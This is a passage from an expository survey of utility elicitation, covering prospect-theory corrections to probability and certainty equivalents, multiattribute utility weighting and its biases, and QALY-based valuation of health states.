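One cause is probability weighting, which is strongest near certainty. The economist Maurice Allais designed the best-known demonstration, and Collins works through a version of it in *Anomalies in expected utility theory*. The first choice is between a sure 2,400 and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Many people choose the sure 2,400 in the first and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

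No utility function allows both. If u(0) = 0, preferring the sure 2,400 means that

u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400)

and subtracting 0.66·u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500). Preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second choice means exactly the opposite. The two choices differ only in that a 66% chance of 2,400 has been replaced, in both options, by a 66% chance of nothing. By the independence axiom, that replacement shouldn't change anyone's preference.

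Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, explains the pattern by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used the formula

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c)

When c is 1, weights equal probabilities. Their median estimate of c was 0.61 for gains, which gives a 1% chance a weight of about 0.06, a 50% chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. Small probabilities therefore get too much weight and large ones too little, with the crossover between 30% and 40%. In Allais's first choice, going from a 99% chance to certainty adds about 0.09 to the weight, about 17 times the 0.005 added by going from 33% to 34% in the second.

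The theory allows a different curve for losses, for which the median c was 0.69. Tversky and Kahneman found a fourfold pattern that fits these curves. People take risks for unlikely gains and avoid them for likely gains, and they do the reverse with losses.

Weighting can also produce the disagreement McCord and de Neufville saw. Suppose a person's utility for money is a straight line, so that £750 has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from £0 to £1,000. If he gives a 75% chance a weight of 0.57, he names £568 as the certainty equivalent of a 75% chance of £1,000, and the analyst gives £568 a utility of 0.75. If the analyst uses bisection instead, the person values a coin flip between £0 and £1,000 at £421, and then a coin flip between £421 and £1,000 at £664. The analyst now gives £664 a utility of 0.75. Both curves wrongly make him look risk averse.

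Weighting would also explain why certainty equivalents showed more risk aversion than trade-off answers in the life-years experiment, since the weights cancel out in the trade-off method.

### Loss aversion and the sure outcome

Weighting can't explain why certainty equivalents and probability equivalents disagree with each other. Whatever weights Maya uses, she must value a 60% chance of £1,000 more than a 50% chance of it, so she can't value both the same as £400.

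Hershey and Schoemaker's preferred explanation is that the two questions give people different reference points. In the probability-equivalent question, the £400 stays fixed while the probability varies, so Maya may come to think of the money as already hers. The lottery then looks like a chance to gain £600 and a risk of losing £400. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion), so she asks for a better chance of winning. In the certainty-equivalent question, Maya has to name the sure amount herself, so it can't be her reference point. If her reference point is £0, the lottery contains only gains.

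Hershey and Schoemaker also considered other explanations, including random error, anchoring on a number in the question, strategic answers and anticipated regret. They concluded that each could produce some bias but none would produce the pattern they found.

The form of the answer may matter too, because people seem to pay more attention to whichever feature of a gamble they have to state as their answer. Psychologists call this scale compatibility, and it also helps to explain the preference reversals covered in a later section. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that having to name a probability makes people dwell on the uncertainty and demand better odds. However, Bleichrodt and colleagues note that the direction of this effect isn't clear, because it depends on whether a respondent focuses on the chance of the good outcome or the chance of the bad one.

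### Correcting the answers

An analyst who knows the biases can work backwards from a person's answer to their utility. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed doing this with prospect theory's estimates in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*.

Take a probability-equivalent question in which the worst outcome has a utility of 0, the best has 1, and the sure outcome has an unknown utility u. If the respondent treats the sure outcome as the reference point, the lottery offers a gain of 1 − u with probability p and a loss of u with probability 1 − p. Write w⁺ and w⁻ for the weighting functions for gains and losses, and L for the number of times more heavily a loss counts than an equal gain. The respondent is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

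w⁺(p)·(1 − u) = L·w⁻(1 − p)·u

Solving for u gives the correction:

**u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + L·w⁻(1 − p)]**

Without any weighting or loss aversion, this reduces to u = p, the usual rule. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of L was 2.25. For an answer of 50%, w⁺(0.5) is 0.42 and w⁻(0.5) is 0.45, so

u = 0.42 / (0.42 + 2.25 × 0.45) ≈ 0.29

Loss aversion does most of the work here. With L at 2.25 and no weighting at all, the result would be 0.31.

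The correction for certainty equivalents is simpler. If the respondent takes the worst outcome as the reference point, nothing counts as a loss, and the utility of the certainty equivalent is w⁺(p). The certainty equivalent of a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes then gets a utility of 0.42 instead of 0.5.

In the 2001 experiment, these corrections removed the systematic discrepancy between the two methods. The parameters were taken from Tversky and Kahneman's earlier work on money, not adjusted to fit the experiment. This makes the result more impressive, because almost any two curves can be made to agree with enough free parameters.

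The correction can overshoot, however. Maya's probability equivalent of 0.6 becomes 0.35 and her certainty equivalent of 0.5 becomes 0.42. The gap has shrunk only slightly and now runs the other way, and both numbers are well below the 0.49 from the trade-off method. Maya is invented, but putting Wakker and Deneffe's average probability equivalents through the formula gives a rough check on real answers:

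| Utility by the trade-off method | Years of life: average answer | Years of life: corrected | Money: average answer | Money: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

For years of life, the correction brings the two lower figures much closer to the trade-off utilities, but it moves the top figure past its trade-off utility to about the same distance on the other side. For money, it improves the lowest figure and makes the other two much worse. The table is weak evidence because it corrects average answers, which can give a different result from correcting each answer and then averaging. But it suggests that the standard parameters correct too much for some questions.

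### A wider test

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the idea on five methods in 2007. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia to attend five sessions at least a week apart, with one method per session. The students valued two states of ill health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years.

The milder state involved some difficulty walking and washing, with moderate pain and anxiety. For 24 years in this state, the median probability equivalent was 68%. In a later session, the researchers offered each student a lottery that gave 24 years in full health with the probability that student had stated earlier, and immediate death otherwise. They asked how many years in the milder state would be as good as the lottery. Consistent students would have answered 24, but the median answer was 27. The students also said how many years in full health the lottery would have to offer to be as good as 24 years in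 the milder state. The consistent answer was again 24, but the median was 28.

The remaining two methods compared one lottery with another. One option was a 35% chance of 24 years in the milder state, with death otherwise. The students gave either the chance of 24 healthy years that would be as good, or the number of healthy years that would be as good at the same 35%. If each year in a given state is worth the same, the median answers imply these utilities for the milder state:

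| What the student adjusted | Other option | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years in the lottery | Sure outcome | 0.79 |
| Probability of full health | Sure outcome | 0.68 |
| Years in the milder state | Lottery | 0.60 |
| Probability of full health | Lottery with a 35% chance | 0.49 |
| Healthy years in the lottery | Lottery with a 35% chance | 0.46 |

The highest number is well over one and a half times the lowest, for the same people and the same illness.

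Five methods make ten pairs, and comparing each pair for two states and three durations gives 60 comparisons. Under expected utility, 44 showed a significant difference. Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters reduced this to 33. Parameters fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15, though a model with four adjustable parameters can more easily fit the answers. The fitted values were milder than the standard ones, with the median L between 1.5 and 2.1. With the standard values, probability equivalents mostly ended up below certainty equivalents, the same overshoot as in Maya's case.

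Nearly all of prospect theory's improvement came from questions that involved a sure outcome. The two methods that compared lotteries already agreed under expected utility, whereas prospect theory predicted that they would disagree. It did so because the students' answers mostly lay between 10% and 20%, where people usually overweight probabilities, but these students apparently didn't. The agreement under expected utility also depended on assuming that every year is worth the same, and it disappeared when the researchers let the value of extra years diminish. They were therefore unwilling to recommend expected utility for comparisons between lotteries on this evidence alone.

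### Average parameters and individual people

Median estimates of weighting and loss aversion are fairly similar across studies, but individuals vary widely. Among the Murcia students, the middle half of the estimates of L spanned about 1.5 on average, almost as much as the typical value. A respondent with no loss aversion who answers 50% means 50%, but the standard correction still turns it into 0.29. This can be a serious mistake for a single client, though it may not matter much for a survey average, since errors in both directions can offset each other.

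Researchers also disagree about the theory that supplies the parameters. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout tested the theory experimentally and concluded that it needs to explain the data much better than it does. Several researchers have claimed that loss aversion depends on context and disappears when the stakes are small. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) reply that those studies may have confused loss aversion with probability weighting or with diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts. If loss aversion does depend on context, a correction calibrated on one kind of question shouldn't be applied to another.

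An analyst can avoid borrowed parameters by measuring each person's own weights, starting from the trade-off method. Maya's trade-off sequence put £410 halfway in utility between £0 and £1,000. If the analyst asks what chance of £1,000 is as good as a sure £410, her answer is the probability she weights at one half, provided she isn't loss averse about the £410. For someone with Tversky and Kahneman's typical weighting curve, it would be about 65%. The analyst can then use bisection with lotteries at that probability instead of coin flips. But if Maya sees the sure £410 as something she could lose, she will name too high a probability, and the rest of her utility curve will be off.

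### Errors in chained questions

Measuring more about each person requires more chained questions, in which an error in one answer carries into later ones. Wakker and Deneffe estimated how fast these errors grow along a trade-off sequence. If each answer contains an independent random error of the same typical size, the accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of answers, so the error in the ninth outcome is about three times the error in the first.

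Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, showed that the inferred utilities behave differently. The analyst sets the first outcome's utility to 0 and the last one's to 1, so by definition neither can be wrong. The uncertainty is greatest in the middle. With n steps, the variance of the utility of the j-th outcome is

j(1 − j/n) · s² / w(p)²

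where s² is the variance of the error in a single answer, measured in utility, and w(p) is the weight of the probability in the lotteries. With four steps, the factor j(1 − j/n) is 0.75, 1 and 0.75 for the three outcomes in between. With eight steps it rises to 2 in the middle. Shorter sequences are therefore more reliable, and so are lotteries in which the outcome being adjusted is likely. Doubling its weight cuts the variance to a quarter.

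Blavatskyy recommends the procedure in which the analyst finds the probability with a weight of one half and then bisects. This procedure minimises the total squared error if trade-off questions are the most error-prone and certainty-equivalent questions the least. That ordering is plausible, but nobody had measured it directly. The procedure is also worthwhile only when the analyst wants many points on the curve. If all the questions are equally error-prone and the weight in the trade-off questions is at most one half, a cautious estimate of the threshold is 19 outcomes, while most studies measure four to six.

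Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random error of this kind can bias a utility curve in a consistent direction, but not in the direction they observed. Handling error better would make each method more precise, but it would not make the methods agree.

### How well the methods agree today

Better experimental practice hasn't removed the disagreement. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (2021), Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 participants four common tasks with real payments, including the bomb game described earlier. They calculated the range of curvature implied by each person's choice in each task and checked whether the ranges matched. The ranges matched in fewer than half of the comparisons between tasks, about as often as if each choice had been drawn at random from those of the whole group. In the earlier studies they review, correlations between tasks run from −0.33 to 0.86.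 One of those studies, by Pedroni and colleagues, used six tasks and found no evidence that people consistently follow either expected utility or prospect theory across tasks.

Holzmeister and Stefan also asked participants how risky they thought their choices were. The ratings tracked the risks people had taken, so someone who gambled more in one task than in another tended to know it. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore object to calling such people inconsistent. If they are right, the methods may disagree partly because people want different things in different tasks, and no correction for bias would make the results agree.

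### Whether an adviser may correct a client's answers

Leaving someone's answers uncorrected isn't neutral, even though correcting them sounds presumptuous. An analyst who takes a 50% answer to mean a utility of 0.5 assumes that the client followed expected utility when answering, and the evidence above suggests that most people don't. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker argue that one can believe people should maximise expected utility without believing that they already do so in interviews.

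Advice based on a corrected utility can contradict what the person said he would choose. Suppose a patient says he would accept an operation that either cures him or kills him only if the chance of a cure were at least 50%. The correction gives his present health a utility of 0.29, so an adviser using it would recommend an operation with a 35% chance of success, which he has just said he would refuse. The recommendation may serve him better than his own answer if he asked for 50% only because the question made him think of his present health as something to lose. But if he would still care that much about losing it after thinking it over, the adviser has overridden his values by adjusting his answer for other people's average biases.

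An adviser who can talk to him should do that instead. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest using several methods, then checking whether their disagreement changes the recommendation. With a 90% chance of a cure, for instance, the recommendation is the same whether his utility is 0.29 or 0.5. If the disagreement does matter, the adviser can ask him to resolve it. The 2001 proposal was meant for cases where this conversation isn't possible, which is common in medicine because the staff who collect the answers often have neither the time nor the training to go back over them.

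## Outcomes that differ in several respects

The questions so far have varied one thing at a time, such as a sum of money or a number of years. Most outcomes people care about differ in several ways at once. Jobs, for example, differ in salary, holiday allowance, commute and boss, and there are far too many combinations to value one by one.

*Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets out the standard solution. The analyst measures a utility function for each attribute separately and combines them with a formula, after checking that the person's preferences allow that formula. For five attributes, this might take 30 questions. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) mentions applications to medical treatment and to choosing sites for airports and power plants. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute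 Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) builds a function with ten attributes for members of a consulting firm.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the person's objectives, such as a good income and time with family.
2. Choose a measurable attribute for each objective, such as salary and days of holiday.
3. Set a worst and a best level for each attribute.
4. Test whether the attributes are independent, in the senses defined below.
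5. Elicit a utility function for each attribute, from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best.
6. Elicit the scaling constants, which put these functions on a common scale.
7. Combine everything and calculate the utility of each option.

Keeney and Sicherman wrote an interactive computer program to help with this. It also lets the user change an answer and see whether the recommendation changes.

The second step is hard because some objectives have no direct measure, so the analyst has to use a proxy. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe an experiment in which people compared ways of controlling pollution. The participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions, which was only a proxy, relative to the illness they wanted to prevent.

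### Testing for independence

Suppose Maya is looking at jobs that pay £30,000 to £50,000 and give 20 to 40 days of holiday. The analyst can test for three conditions.

*Preferential independence* means that when outcomes differ in only some attributes, her ranking of them doesn't depend on the levels of the others. With only pay and holiday, it holds as long as she always wants more of each. A third attribute, such as commuting time, makes the condition harder to satisfy. The analyst might ask: "If your commute were 20 minutes, how much extra pay would make up for losing ten days of holiday? What if it were 90 minutes?" If her answers differ, her trade-off between pay and holiday depends on the commute, and the condition fails.

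*Utility independence* is the same idea applied to lotteries. Pay is utility independent of holiday if Maya's choices between gambles on pay don't depend on how much holiday she gets. The analyst asks: "Every job on offer gives 20 days of holiday. What sure salary would be as good as a coin flip between £30,000 and £50,000? What if every job gave 40 days?" Maya says £38,000 both times. The analyst also has to ask about gambles on holiday at different salaries, because pay can be utility independent of holiday without the reverse being true.

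*Additive independence* means that only the chances of each salary and each holiday allowance matter to Maya, not how they are paired. To test this, the analyst offers her two coin flips. The first gives either £50,000 with 40 days or £30,000 with 20 days. The second gives either £50,000 with 20 days or £30,000 with 40 days. Both give her an even chance of each salary and each allowance, so under additive independence she would find them equally good, but she prefers the first.

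Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, but the reverse implications do not hold. A single answer can show that a condition fails, but the analyst has to repeat the question at several levels to be reasonably confident that it holds.

### The additive and multiplicative forms

Let u₁(x) be the utility of salary x and u₂(y) the utility of y days of holiday, each on its own scale from 0 to 1. A job with the worst salary and the worst holiday has a utility of 0, and a job with the best of both has a utility of 1. On this scale, the scaling constant k₁ is the utility of a job with the best salary and the worst holiday, and the scaling constant k₂ is the utility of a job with the worst salary and the best holiday.

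If pay is utility independent of holiday, then for any fixed y the overall utility describes the same choices as u₁, so it can differ from u₁ only in its zero and unit:

u(x, y) = A(y) + B(y)·u₁(x)

At the lowest salary u₁ is 0, so A(y) is the utility of the lowest salary with y days of holiday. If holiday is also utility independent of pay, this is k₂u₂(y). At the highest salary, utility rises from k₁ to 1 as the holiday improves, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(y). B(y) is the difference between the two, and substituting gives

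**u(x, y) = k₁u₁(x) + k₂u₂(y) + (1 − k₁ − k₂)·u₁(x)·u₂(y)**

To find k₁, the analyst asks Maya what chance of the best job would make a gamble between the best and worst jobs as good as a guaranteed job with £50,000 and 20 days' holiday. She says 60%, so k₁ = 0.6. For a job with £30,000 and 40 days she says 30%, so k₂ = 0.3. That leaves 0.1 for the last term, the interaction between pay and holiday.

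Analysts often write the same function in a multiplicative form:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k₁u₁)(1 + k·k₂u₂)

Multiplying this out gives an interaction term of k·k₁·k₂, so k = 0.1/(0.6 × 0.3), or about 0.56. A positive k means that each attribute is worth more when the other is good. Perhaps Maya enjoys money more when she has time off to spend it. A negative k means that one attribute partly makes up for a lack of the other. When k is 0, the constants add up to 1 and the function takes the additive form, u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂.

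The function also explains Maya's preference between the two coin flips. The first has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, and the second has ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45.

With more attributes, the multiplicative form has one factor for each, provided that every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest. Setting everything to its best level gives an equation for k:

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁)(1 + k·k₂)(1 + k·k₃)…

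For constants of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, k is about 0.37.

The choice of form can change the recommendation. Suppose Maya has two offers. Her earlier answer gives £38,000 a utility of 0.5 on the pay scale, and her answer to a similar question gives 35 days a utility of 0.9 on the holiday scale. An analyst who wrongly assumes the additive form would rescale Maya's constants to 0.67 and 0.33, so that they add up to 1 but keep their two-to-one ratio.

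| Job | Pay (u₁) | Holiday (u₂) | Additive form | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £50,000 (1) | 20 days (0) | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| B | £38,000 (0.5) | 35 days (0.9) | 0.633 | 0.615 |

The additive form gives job A the higher utility, but Maya prefers job B. The form overrates jobs that are excellent in one respect and poor in another, because it leaves out the extra value she gets when a job is good in both.

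The scaling constants come from probability equivalents, which tend to be too high, as the previous section showed. This can make attributes seem to interact when they don't. Suppose someone's true constants are 0.55 and 0.45, so the additive form is right, but their answers give 0.65 and 0.55. These add up to 1.2, which makes k about −0.56 instead of 0. The analyst can reduce this problem by getting the ratio of the constants from a question that doesn't involve a gamble. For example, Maya might say that £30,000 with 40 days is as good as £38,000 with 20 days, which means that k₂ = 0.5k₁. The analyst then needs only one gamble to fix the size of the constants.

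If Maya's answers fail the independence tests, the analyst can try redefining the attributes or use a slower method. For each job, Maya says what salary with 20 days of holiday would be just as good, and the analyst looks up the utility of that salary. Even £50,000 with 20 days of holiday wouldn't quite match job B, so the analyst would fix the salary at £50,000 and ask how much holiday she would need with it. This method needs no independence condition, but Maya has to answer an extra question about every job.

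### Weights and ranges

Analysts often assume the additive form and ask people for the weights directly. A weight measures how much the person gains when an attribute goes from the bottom of its scale to the top, so it depends on where the scale begins and ends. For example, a person can't meaningfully answer "How important is price?" without knowing the range of possible prices.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of choosing a flat. Suppose that cutting the rent from $300 to $280 is as valuable to someone as cutting the distance to work from 15 miles to 5. If rent and distance are each scored on a 100-point scale, and the rent cut covers 10 points while the distance cut covers 50, rent must get five times the weight of distance. But if the distance scale runs only from 15 miles to 5, the distance cut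 covers all 100 points and rent must get ten times the weight, even though the person's preferences are the same.

They also give the rule for adjusting a weight. If the new range covers a fraction T of the old range's utility, the analyst multiplies the weight by T and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. For example, suppose someone uses the additive form with weights of 0.67 for pay and 0.33 for holiday, and has Maya's utility curve for pay. If every job that pays less than £38,000 disappears, the remaining range covers half of the old utility. The weight on pay falls to 0.33, the same as holiday, so each has a weight of 0.5 after rescaling.

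Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, shows what can happen without this adjustment. A buyer compares three cars, giving price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. Each car is scored on each attribute from 0 (worst available) to 10 (best). The Cavalier gets 10 for price and 0 for everything else, while the Accord gets 0 for price and 10 for everything else. The Cavalier wins by 7 points to 3, so a saving of $200 outweighs better mileage, performance and style. If the buyer meant the 0.7 for a price range of $8,000, the correct weight for a range of $200 is only about 0.18, and the Accord wins easily.

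### Ways of getting weights

*Direct rating* is the quickest method. The respondent gives the least important attribute 10 points, or the most important one 100, and rates the others in proportion. The ranges may appear on the page, but the respondent can ignore them.

In *swing weighting*, the respondent compares the ranges directly. They imagine an option at the worst level on every attribute and choose which attribute to move to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the respondent rates the other swings against it. Maya would start with £30,000 and 20 days. She would probably raise the salary first and might then say that going from 20 to 40 days is worth half as much as going from £30,000 to £50,000, which gives weights of 0.67 for salary and 0.33 for days.

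*Trade-off questions* look for two options that the respondent finds equally good, as when Maya matched £30,000 and 40 days with £38,000 and 20 days. The respondent never has to put a number on importance, but the comparisons are harder and can seem artificial. (These questions are different from the trade-off method for gambles described earlier.)

In *conjoint analysis*, a method from market research, respondents rate, rank or choose between complete descriptions of products without being asked about weights. The analyst then works out which weights would best reproduce their answers. Suppose someone rates four jobs out of 100, giving 0 to the worst, 30 to the one with only the longer holiday, 60 to the one with only the higher salary and 100 to the one with both. The higher salary adds 60 points when the holiday is short and 70 when it is long, an average of 65. The longer holiday adds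 an average of 35. The ratings also show an interaction, since the higher salary adds 10 points more when the holiday is long. But six attributes with four levels each make 4,096 products, so respondents see only a small selection and analysts usually have to ignore most interactions. The weights also still depend on the ranges of the attributes. If a survey finds that price accounts for 40% of a decision, this applies only to the prices in the survey. A later section covers the statistical model for choices.

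### Insensitivity to ranges

People who rate the importance of attributes mostly don't adjust their ratings when an attribute's range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 students to weight six attributes of flats and of sites for a natural gas plant, then changed the range of one attribute and asked again. They explicitly told the students to take the ranges into account. Four students couldn't follow the instructions. The other 20 gave 40 revised weights, of which only 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct.

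Most of the required changes were small, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment. The researchers ran a second experiment that required a larger change. They described three cars that differed only in mileage and weight, and said that mileage was twice as important as weight given the mileages available. Then they supposed that every car's mileage could be doubled. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from two to one to four to one. Of the 34 students who saw the simpler instructions, 24 said the importance weights should stay the same and five gave the right answer. Another 35 students saw instructions that told them to change the importance weights, and this seems to have made things worse. Thirteen gave importance weights that didn't add up to one, and 14 moved them in the wrong direction.

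Later researchers measured this with an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Monat collects the results, including a 1995 study by Fischer in which the index was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Questions that make people compare one attribute's range with another's therefore do much better, though no method reached 1. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports less bias when the analyst derived the weights by regression than when respondents gave ratios directly, which is some evidence for methods like conjoint analysis.

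Even an index of 0.62 isn't always enough to correct the choice. In Monat's example, it would lower the weight on price only from 0.7 to 0.51, and the Cavalier would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94. But Monat designed the example to make the error matter. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, using the students' weights instead of the correct ones changed which option came out best in only three of 40 cases.

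Monat's solution is to keep people's importance ratings and change the scales instead. The buyer names an excellent price and a terrible one, say $12,000 and $20,000, and the analyst scores the cars between those two. A difference of $200 then has little effect. Monat tried this on 42 students and staff, using similar cars. The Accord came out best for all 42, compared with 41 under swing weighting. Swing weighting also put the Cavalier above the Saturn for six people, which Monat counts as an error, while the new method did so for none. Two thirds of the participants preferred rating importance over swing weighting.

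The experiment doesn't show that the new weights were more accurate. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn and only slightly worse in mileage and style, so some of the six may really have preferred it. The method also depends heavily on the prices people name. Their terrible prices ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and naming $60,000 makes every difference in price count for less. The analyst then multiplies the price scores by an importance rating that the respondent gave without reference to that range. If the respondent had a narrower range in mind, the original problem returns. Using the wide scale but asking for swing weights on it would probably be safer. The swing weight is what matches the scale to the person's preferences, so this wouldn't adjust for the range twice, as Monat claims it would.

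### Splitting an attribute

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the attributes. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to objectives described in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less when people judged whole options.

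*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the effect by assuming that people start with equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose a respondent's true weights are 0.67 for pay and 0.33 for holiday, but she moves only halfway from equal weights to her true ones. With two attributes, she starts at 0.50 for pay and stops at 0.58. If the analyst splits holiday into its length and the freedom to choose the dates, she starts at 0.33 for pay and stops at 0.50. Pay's weight falls by 0.08 although the jobs are the same. An analyst who can estimate how far people move can reverse the calculation to recover the true weights.

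According to *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute can also reduce its weight, because people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes rather than how much they care about each. For example, someone might always give 100 points to the top attribute, 50 to the next and 25 to the third. If pay comes first and holiday second, pay gets 100 of the 150 points, a weight of 0.67. If the analyst splits pay into salary and pension, holiday may matter more than either part alone and so come first. Salary and pension then get 75 of the 175 points, so the total weight of pay falls to 0.43.

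Researchers have also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) points out that averages over a large group tend towards equal weights, so they can't show that any individual is biased. Warning people about the bias seems to help some of them. When researchers trained students and local residents before asking them to weight the effects of regulating a lake and river, most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents still gave a topic more weight in proportion to the number of parts it had.

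Marttunen and colleagues looked for these biases in 61 real applications, mostly in water management and energy planning. Many used hierarchies, in which people first weight broad objectives, such as cost and the environment, and then divide each weight among more specific ones. This largely prevents a broad objective from gaining weight just because it has more specific objectives under it, but each of those may then get too little weight. This seemed to happen in the 61 cases, and only five of the hierarchies had the same number of specific objectives in every branch. However, Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence that people simply favour equal weights.

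An analyst can check for splitting bias by asking the respondent for the weights again with the attributes grouped differently. If the recommendation changes, the respondent should compare the leading options directly.

### Preferences with other things equal

Some people find it unnatural to assign weights but have no trouble saying "I'd rather have a tutor who got an A in software engineering, other things being equal." *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie, 2002) gives statements like this an exact meaning. The statement ranks any two tutors who differ only in that grade. If one tutor has the A but the other has graduated and can work on Tuesdays, the statement doesn't rank them.

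A single statement can still rank many pairs of outcomes. If 20 yes-or-no features describe each tutor, a preference about one feature ranks 2¹⁹ pairs of tutors, or about 524,000. To turn a set of statements into numbers, a program can draw an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that the statements rank below it. It can then use the length of the longest chain of arrows leading down from an outcome as that outcome's utility. If the arrows form a loop, the statements contradict each other and no utility function fits them. In the worst case, McGeachie's method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, though independence between features reduces the work. The resulting utilities are only ordinal, so they can't be used to compare gambles.

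Comparisons between outcomes with specific levels can narrow down the weights in an additive function. Suppose Maya prefers £50,000 with 20 days to £30,000 with 40 days, other things being equal. Then k₁ must be greater than k₂, so pay has a weight of more than 0.5. She also prefers job B, with £38,000 and 35 days, to job A, with £50,000 and 20 days. This means that 0.5k₁ + 0.9k₂ is greater than k₁, so pay has a weight of less than about 0.64. If two jobs come out in the same order for every weight in that range, the analyst can rank them without asking further questions. But Maya's two-to-one ratio would give pay a weight of 0.67, which is outside the range. The analyst can find this inconsistency without asking about any new gambles, and it means that either Maya has made a mistake or the additive form is wrong for her.

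*The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007) combines such statements with numerical trade-offs. One example is a person repainting a house who says that colour is five times as important as price. McGeachie takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast with better colour as with better price, so that one partial derivative of the utility function is five times the other. But measuring the price in cents instead of dollars would make utility rise a hundred times more slowly per unit of price, so "five times" means nothing until the units of both price and colour are fixed. A traveller who says that saving an hour is worth $50 avoids this problem by stating the units.

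## Measuring the utility of states of health

Health agencies elicit utilities on a large scale because they have to compare treatments that do different kinds of good. One drug may give cancer patients another six months, while another relieves migraines and adds no time at all. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. It compares them in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which multiply the time a person spends in each state of health by the utility of that state:

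QALYs = u(h₁)·t₁ + u(h₂)·t₂ + …

Full health has a utility of 1 and being dead has a utility of 0. Multiplying the years spent in a state of health by its utility gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so five years at 0.6 followed by ten years at 0.8 make 3 + 8 = 11 QALYs. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings, so a drug that costs £24,000 more than the existing one and adds 1.2 QALYs costs an extra £20,000 for each QALY it adds.

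This is a utility function with two attributes, health and length of life. The additive form can't work, because better health is worth nothing to someone with no time left to live. Multiplying the two attributes is right for a person who treats gambles on length of life the same way in every state of health, and who finds a sure ten years as good as a coin flip between five and fifteen. Adding up periods spent in different states of health also requires that the value of a year doesn't depend on what comes before or after it. The coin-flip condition is the most doubtful. In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment, participants valued extra years less the more they already had.

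### Four ways to value a state

Suppose Maya is asked to imagine ten years with moderate pain and some trouble working.

The standard gamble is a probability-equivalent question in which the gamble's outcomes are ten years in full health and immediate death. If these have utilities 1 and 0, then u(h) = p, where p is the chance of full health at which a person is indifferent between the gamble and ten years in health state h. Maya needs an 80% chance of full health to accept the gamble, so her utility for the state is 0.8.

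The time trade-off does not use a lottery. Maya says how many years in full health, x, would be as good as t years in state h, and her utility for the state is u(h) = x/t. She says seven years in full health would be as good as ten in the state, so u(h) = 0.7. Interviewers usually find x through a series of choices. In *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, about a disease that makes the skin blister, interviewers offered each participant ten years in the state or a shorter life in full health, and changed the length of the shorter life until the participant was indifferent between the two.

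On a visual rating scale, Maya marks the state on a line from 0 for the worst health she can imagine to 100 for the best. Death may fall somewhere above 0, so she has to rate it as well:

u(h) = (rating of h − rating of dead) / (rating of full health − rating of dead)

If she rates the state 60, death 10 and full health 100, the state's rescaled score is (60 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.56. This method is the hardest of the four to defend as a measure of utility because she doesn't have to give up anything to reach that number.

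In a discrete choice task, respondents only say which of two states they would prefer. The analyst works out the values from how often people choose each one. In the simplest model, if a share s chooses state A over state B, then

V(A) − V(B) = ln[s/(1 − s)]

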